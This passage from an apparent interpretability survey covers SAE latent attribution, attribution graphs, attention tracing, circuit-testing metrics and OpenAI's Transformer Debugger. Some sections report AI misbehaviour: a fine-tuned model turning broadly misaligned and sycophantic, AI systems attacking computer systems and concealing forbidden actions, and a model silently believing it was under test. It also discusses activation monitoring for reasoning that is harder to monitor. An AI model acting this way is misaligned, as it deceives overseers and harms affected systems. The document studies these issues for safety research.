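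### OpenAI's latent attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing, two of TDB's authors, used attribution to search for latents behind misbehaviour. They wanted to replace an earlier method that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. That method picked the latents whose activations had changed most, then steered the model with each one by adding or subtracting its direction while the model generated text. But the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, and often there is no second model to compare with.

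Their new method starts from mean ablation. For a prompt followed by a completion $C$, let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, and $\bar a$ the average activation over a large set of prompts. The activation's projection on a latent's direction is $p = a_t\cdot d_i$, and its average value is $\bar p = \bar a\cdot d_i$. The target quantity is how much the loss $L$ on the completion would rise if the projection moved to that average:

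$$\Delta L = L(p \to \bar p) - L(p)$$

A rise in the loss means the completion has become less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it. Measuring this exactly takes one forward pass per latent, and the team typically uses an SAE with 2 million latents. With $g_t$ as the gradient of the loss at $a_t$, the usual first-order approximation gives:

$$\Delta L \approx -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,(p - \bar p)$$

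If the projection is 5, its average is 1, and the gradient along the direction is −0.02, the estimated rise is $0.02 \times 4 = 0.08$. A latent scores high only if its direction makes the completion more likely and is more present than usual in this prompt. Using the gradient alone would also pick out latents that could cause the completion but played no part in it. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on completions that the model produced.

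The formula uses the projection of the full activation instead of the SAE's encoder. The model therefore never runs on a reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't change its behaviour. However, a latent the encoder would leave at zero can still get a score if its direction overlaps with those of active latents.

Most of what makes a misaligned answer likely also makes any fluent answer likely, so the method samples an acceptable completion $C'$ from the same prompt and subtracts its attribution. Since prompt tokens can't attend to the completion, their activations are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ. If the gradient for the acceptable answer is −0.005 in the example, its attribution is 0.02 and the difference is 0.06. A latent that supports both answers equally scores zero, like a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally in the name task. Averaging over prompt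 tokens and many pairs of completions reduces noise.

### Two case studies and one latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had become misaligned on topics well beyond health. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. When they projected the latents' directions through the unembedding, several gave tokens such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

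They suppressed each latent on the attribution list separately in the misaligned model and strengthened it in an aligned one, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

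The second case study examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The study used 148 pairs, and the latents chosen by attribution again steered the model better than those chosen by activation difference.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It was also the strongest of the tested latents for steering toward either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its top tokens through the unembedding included "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the passages that activated it most were mainly political argument. Steering with it produced text that GPT-5 described as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

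Suppressing a latent in the misaligned model is the more relevant steering test of whether the latent contributes to the misbehaviour. If bad answers become rarer, the model's behaviour probably depended at least partly on that direction. Strengthening the latent in an aligned model, which is the kind of test that produced the 53% and 40% figures, shows only that the direction *can* produce the behaviour. A direction that makes any text incendiary would probably lead to badly graded answers in any model, whatever caused the fine-tuned model to misbehave.

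The evidence connecting the latent to the original completions is its high attribution, which is a gradient estimate. Neither test identifies what activated the latent or which later components used it. The later components may matter a great deal for steering, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

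### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to try to trace those connections. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they examined how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The first step is to replace the MLPs with learned features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

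$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream, $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. For open models, the team estimates that training takes about 210 hours on one H100 for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

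When these features replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its top token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the modified model disagrees with the original too often to be treated as equivalent to it.

The graph therefore uses a *local* replacement model, built for a single prompt. This model adds each layer's reconstruction error back as a fixed vector and freezes the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

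With attention and normalization frozen, the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is:

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of contributions from every path from $s$ to $t$ that goes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. One backward pass per target gives all of its incoming edges. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold, so they decompose that input exactly on this prompt.

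Suppose a "say a D" feature receives an input of 1.2 from a "Digital" feature, 0.5 from other features and 0.3 from an error term, so "Digital" supplies 60% of the total. If "say a D" supplies half the input to the "DAG" logit, the path from "Digital" through "say a D" to the logit has a strength of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's inputs to sum to one, as in the example. With $A$ now standing for this scaled matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is:

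$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning then removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. For another acronym, they left 55 nodes. Because of the absolute values, two paths that cancel each other both count as influential.

The analyst then groups features that play the same role. Three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the analyst merges them into one "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because they found no automatic method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. In the simplified graph for "DAG", each of the three words leads to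 features for its first letter, and these lead to features for "say DAG".

### Testing the graph

A graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a supernode's features to the negative of their normal values, then check whether the other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59. The graph shows one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. It seems to have added 9 to itself to get the last digit and kept the tens digit from the other paths. But by the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, and the model answered 91, so the explanation's match with 98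 may be partly luck.

Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. The whole pattern of changes after an intervention was harder to predict. One layer later, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

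The case studies also make agreement somewhat easier to get. The team tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, as in the graph, so these tests can't detect effects that come from changing where a head attends.

A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the mechanism too much. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses this path into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other along the way. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

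### Error nodes and missing causes

The reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what activated the features for refusal.

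Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from nodes other than error nodes. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

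These scores depend on the number of active features as well as on accuracy. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four ways of deciding which features are active, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best, which gave the influence more routes through features.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity may explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain a made-up answer, an analyst would need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

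Freezing the attention weights probably causes the most serious gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the output but not why the heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". The sentence about Mary and John should have the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

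### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the stream at the position that attends (the query side) and the stream at the position it attends to (the key side). If SAEs divide both vectors into features, the score divides into pairs:

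$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions on the query and key sides. A hundred active features on each side give 10,000 pairs, which the analyst sorts by size. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge, so that the analyst knows which heads to examine.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had marked "Sally" as such a name earlier, when features for a first name matched features for a title just before it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the copying heads compute their attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic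 aunt names.

They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small.

The method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the token "B". The new graph identified heads that tend to attend to whatever the model has marked as a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice.

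To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt at hand. And since positions compete for attention in the softmax, a high score for one position is only part of the reason it received the most attention. A full explanation also has to identify what kept the other positions' scores lower.

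In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, without starting from an SAE. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained replacements for both attention and MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

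One can also change the model to make it easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 further training that made most of its attention weights zero. Explaining 90% of an edge in its attribution graphs then took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the altered model may not use the same mechanisms as the original.

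### A case for going back to neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) argues that neurons are more readable than most of this work assumes, which matters because all these learned features are approximations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. When the researchers looked only at strong activations and how later neurons used them, most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

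AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Bushnaq's warning about linear scales also applies here, because in a model this good a 2.9% rise in loss could represent a lot of training compute.

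In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and suggests that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, seemed to have arbitrary mixtures of roles. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, circuit analysts could trace neurons directly, without reconstruction error.

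### Anthropic's change of priorities

The team behind attribution graphs has shifted its focus away from complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's main long-term goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

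Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the current needs of safety work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and a partial account may be enough for that.

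According to Lindsey, concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to develop monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. One approach is to translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful explanations.

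## Testing a proposed circuit

Patching, gradient scores and attribution graphs all lead to a proposal: a set of components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. Most of these parts earned their place by scoring well one at a time, so it remains open whether they can do the job together and whether the analyst has missed something. Four tests address this:

1. Ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears.
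2. Ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives.
3. Repeat both tests on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit.
4. Compare the results with those of random circuits of the same size.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a model may fail simply from losing machinery that every task needs. Li and Subramani therefore built the random comparison into their score. They ablate the circuit, then a random set of the same size from outside it, with the same mix of attention heads and MLPs:

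$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 20% without the circuit and 75% without the random set. The score is (75 − 20)/90, or 61%. The raw drop of 70 points would have overstated the circuit's importance, since removing any set of that size lowers accuracy by about 15 points.

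### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For the second test, let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ the full model's. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For their circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

Because the formula compares two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 5 and 1, the gap is zero. The effects of missing components can cancel too. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit about half the size, without the negative and backup name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit despite being less complete.

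They added completeness to catch such omissions. A complete circuit should respond to damage as the full model does, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit's components, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If a model has two identical mechanisms, each enough on its own to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works.

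26 heads have too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups such as all the name movers, and subsets built by a greedy search to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference, using odd mixtures of heads from several groups. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and they could not say what those mixtures meant.

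Minimality asks whether every component belongs. For each component $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the others whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The subset $K$ is necessary because a backup head may have no effect until the name mover heads are removed. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the analyst may choose a different $K$ for each head.

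Faithfulness also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. A search may select a head because of just one of its outgoing connections, but many studies then keep all of that head's connections when they test the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping them all raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### What to put in a component's place

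Ablation always replaces a component's output with something else. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage this causes. Deletion removes information that the model was using, and it is the only one of the two that shows what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

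Their own method replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. With $M_A(X,a)$ as the model's output when component $A$ is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ as the distance from the full model's output:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

The table compares the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. The last column gives the damage from ablating the median head or MLP, relative to optimal ablation.

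| Ablation | Replacement | Main drawback | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Later components may rely on the usual average | 9.0 |
| Mean | Average over a set of prompts | Keeps whatever those prompts have in common | 3.0 |
| Resample | Value from a random other prompt | Inserts facts about that prompt | 5.6 |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched prompt with three random names | Needs a suitable matched prompt | 1.1 |
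| Optimal | Trained constant | Needs training for each task and circuit | 1.0 |

The choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit looks close to the best possible or poor. When Li and Janson used optimal ablation on everything outside the 26 heads of the hand-built name circuit, the best circuit of the same size that they could find had a loss only 29% lower. With the other ablation methods, smaller circuits had a loss 84–85% lower than the hand-built one. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

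Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss of the total ablations because its replacement constant is trained to minimize loss. A constant can't encode which name is right on a given prompt, but it can preserve facts that hold for every prompt. This was a problem in an early version of the tests on the name circuit, which used mean ablation over the task's own sentences. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect because the average still contained the information that *some* name had occurred twice. Wang and colleagues switched to averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. Optimal ablation could bring the problem back if its constant is trained on the task's own sentences.

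### The name circuit under causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a more detailed claim about which routes through the model matter and what information they carry. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the claim implies that this should make no difference. If the claim is right, the behaviour should persist.

One of the researchers who found the name circuit later tested it this way. All the MLPs could operate along the circuit's paths. Among the attention heads, only those in the circuit were left unscrubbed, and only for the queries, keys, values and positions specified in the circuit diagram. The logit difference averaged 1.85, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give "John" the higher logit on about one sentence in five, compared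 with 0.7% for the intact model. A second version preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, except that the first MLP could still supply the name movers' keys and values. The average fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

The figures of 87%, 50% and 22% differ partly because the tests checked different claims. The original test fixed the outputs of excluded heads at averages but let the remaining heads and all the MLPs interact freely. The first scrubbing test also required the routes in the circuit diagram to be correct, and the second required the circuit to work with very little help from MLPs, whose role the circuit did not explain.

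The result also depends on what replaces the original activations. An average blends the names together, while a resampled activation carries particular names from another sentence and can direct a head's attention to the wrong position. In Li and Janson's results for circuits of 1,000 connections, the lowest loss under resampling was about three times the lowest loss under mean ablation. Random replacements also add variation, so the wide spread probably reflects both gaps in the explanation and noise from the test. None of the three figures can be treated as the definitive share of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

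### Components that compensate

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is. Ablation also understates a component's importance when later components partly compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair.

In the best-known example, disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then identified eight backup heads, which already behaved in several different ways before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names about equally and copied them, and the last two favoured the first or second "John".

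Compensation can also hide most of the effect of removing a single head. In the TransformerLens tutorial's figures, changes in later components offset about 79% of L9H9's direct contribution when that head is removed. Some of this may not come from backup heads, because L10H7 has less to suppress without L9H9.

McGrath and colleagues, who measured the 70% compensation for deleted middle layers, called this behaviour the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They saw it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused it.

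Later work has found redundancy that does not depend on backup components becoming active after damage. Makou and colleagues cite a study by Dutta and others in which several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B wrote the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified three connections in GPT-2 that each seemed dispensable. Removing any one left accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

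If ablating a single component has little effect, backup components may be compensating for it, which is a reason to ablate groups of components and to compare the total effect with the direct effect. Testing the circuit alone doesn't reveal backups the analyst left out, because that test switches them off. Testing for completeness can reveal them.

### New prompts

A good account of a circuit should predict where the model will fail. The name circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names occur twice. In one, John and Mary go to a store, a second sentence says Mary had a good day, and John then hands over some milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

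This is good evidence for duplicate detection but weaker evidence for the full circuit. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The heads that steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

Another test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, or two people and three. In only 43 of 136 pairs did each circuit work on the other's variant. The median overlap between the circuits' most important connections (those in both circuits divided by those in either) was 0.54 for these pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, so structural similarity is a poor guide to whether a circuit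 will transfer.

The circuits that Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words did transfer. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the team also trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the circuits for the two differed in both structure and function. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, but together they suggest that circuits transfer better across changes in vocabulary than across changes in sentence structure.

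### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all the tests described so far and still be uninformative about its task. In a May 2026 study, Li and Subramani proposed two more requirements. The same parts should recur across examples of a task (consistency), and ablating them should harm performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit does (specificity).

For five models and six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples. Each task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

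| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent but almost completely unspecific, while the neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features (SAE latents) were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

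Much of the overlap comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start marker. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in the coarse circuits were MLPs, and unsurprisingly, ablating them damages every task. The result is weaker evidence about hand-built circuits like the one for the name task, which contains only attention heads at particular positions.

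Li and Subramani also defend shared circuits. A model may generalize because it reuses the same retrieval and copying operations, and if so, the shared core deserves study in its own right. Circuits that aren't specific can also be informative about performance. Sun found that models generalized better on addition, Boolean expressions and questions about sports when their circuits were more consistent across variants of the task. Prompting the model to reason step by step could make its circuits more consistent.

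### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and argue that it should be reported with a measure of uncertainty. They computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

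They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, for the name task, subject–verb agreement and completing a war's end year. In the main test they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The average overlap between two circuits found on these datasets was 0.561. The average was 0.790 for freshly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

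Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones did. Resampling does leave each dataset with fewer distinct prompts, and the averages aren't fully comparable because the team did not paraphrase the agreement task. The 0.561 is better treated as a reason for caution about small samples than as a general estimate of how reliable circuits are.

Settings sometimes mattered even more. On the war task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one change in how the method combined scores across prompts produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit. However, some of these comparisons involve poor circuits, and two tiny circuits that both fail to explain a behaviour can easily differ. On the name task, the Llama circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

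Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They also point out that treating all connections equally could hide a stable core surrounded by less stable connections.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data would reduce sampling noise, but it might not lead to a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though not to one.

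Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task. Their method trains a mask that switches connections on or off, then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. On a task that requires producing the right name, it found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

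The paper concludes that the model contains many circuits for the task, all active in normal operation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that many circuits can pass the test. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, so what remains of the second circuit does not maintain accuracy without the first. Either the few connections they share are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

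The smallest circuit they found suggests how that could happen. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of L10H7, then to the output. With all but these three connections set to zero, the model picked the right name 86.7% of the time. Yet L10H7 is a negative name mover, a head that normally makes the model less likely to pick the right name. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend equally to every position and suppress the word at each one. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" should be suppressed more, which would lead the model to favor "Mary". If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut that zero ablation created.

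Stricter tests also allow fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC, a method that prunes connections one by one, and changed only the order in which it visited the heads. With zero ablation, about 4% of all the connections found appeared in every run, compared with 29% when they used activations from corrupted prompts. Another method gave more consistent circuits when it had to match the model's full output instead of only the correct name.

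A proposed circuit may still not be the only one that explains the behavior. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Chen and colleagues consider the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant, but argue against calling any one of them *the* mechanism. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation that lets someone predict or control a model may be enough for that purpose, but that finding out what the model really does requires stricter criteria.

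### What a credible circuit report states

- The model, the prompt templates, the measure and the number of prompts, with separate prompts for finding and testing the circuit.
- The type of ablation, the source of the replacement values, and the result under at least one other type.
- Whether the test kept whole components or only the selected connections.
- Scores for the full model, the circuit alone, the model without the circuit, and random circuits matched in size and type, with the spread across prompts.
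- The largest completeness gap found, and how the authors searched for it.
- The circuit's overlap and performance across resampled data and reasonable changes of settings.
- How the circuit does on new variants of the task, and how much its removal harms unrelated tasks.
- Whether the authors looked for a different circuit that passes the same tests.

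## Transformer Debugger and other interactive tools

OpenAI built Transformer Debugger (TDB) for the early stage of circuit analysis, when an analyst has one puzzling prompt and doesn't yet know which of the model's components to examine with a script. TDB's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes this as "rapid exploration before needing to write code". A user can ask about a contrast between two tokens or why attention head H attends to token T. Later steps, such as resampling prompts, matching random circuits and searching for completeness gaps, require code.

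### The two programs inside TDB

TDB consists of an activation server and a neuron viewer. The server, written in Python, runs the model and does the calculations, and the viewer is a web application that displays the results in the user's browser. *Static Component Dependencies* (2025), an automated analysis of the repository, counted 26,384 lines of code, 75% of them in the Python part and 24% in the viewer.

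When a user submits a prompt, the server runs it through a small library that OpenAI wrote for GPT-2 models and their sparse autoencoders. Hooks in the library record the activations, and the server turns them into scores. The viewer can also show the passages that activate a component most strongly and a machine-written explanation of what those passages have in common. According to *Activation Server*, OpenAI's documentation for this part, the server reads these explanations from online storage. OpenAI prepared them earlier from texts other than the user's prompt.

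The server can also load autoencoders for the MLPs, the attention layers or both. Each autoencoder adds a button to the interface ("Use MLP autoencoder" or "Use Attention autoencoder") that switches between the model's own units and SAE latents.

TDB scores each neuron separately at every token, and each head separately at every pair of tokens. For example, it scores L9H9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary" separately from L9H9 attending from "to" to "John". The sentence about Mary and John has 15,120 combinations of a head and a pair of tokens, in addition to the half-million neuron activations, which is too many to inspect without a ranking.

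The code can calculate a component's direct effect, and it can multiply activation by gradient to estimate the total effect. It scores the connection from component A to a later component B in a similar way:

$$\text{edge}_{A\to B} = \frac{dm}{dB}\cdot\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\cdot w_A$$

Here $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as Mary's lead over John, $x$ is the residual stream just before B, and $w_A$ is the vector that A writes. If that vector raises B's activation by 0.5, and each unit of B's activation raises Mary's lead by 0.8, the connection's score is 0.4. When B is an attention head, its query, key and value get separate scores. All of these scores are linear estimates, so they can be wrong where the actual effect is nonlinear.

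### A session on Mary and John

OpenAI published four demonstration videos with TDB, two of them about investigating the name mover heads. The session below uses the functions described in the README, and the expected results come from earlier work on this circuit.

The user enters "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and asks why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John". In a ranking by direct effect, L9H9 attending to "Mary" should be near the top, and L10H7 should have a large negative score. A ranking by estimated total effect can also include the heads that detect the repeated "John", even though their direct effect is zero.

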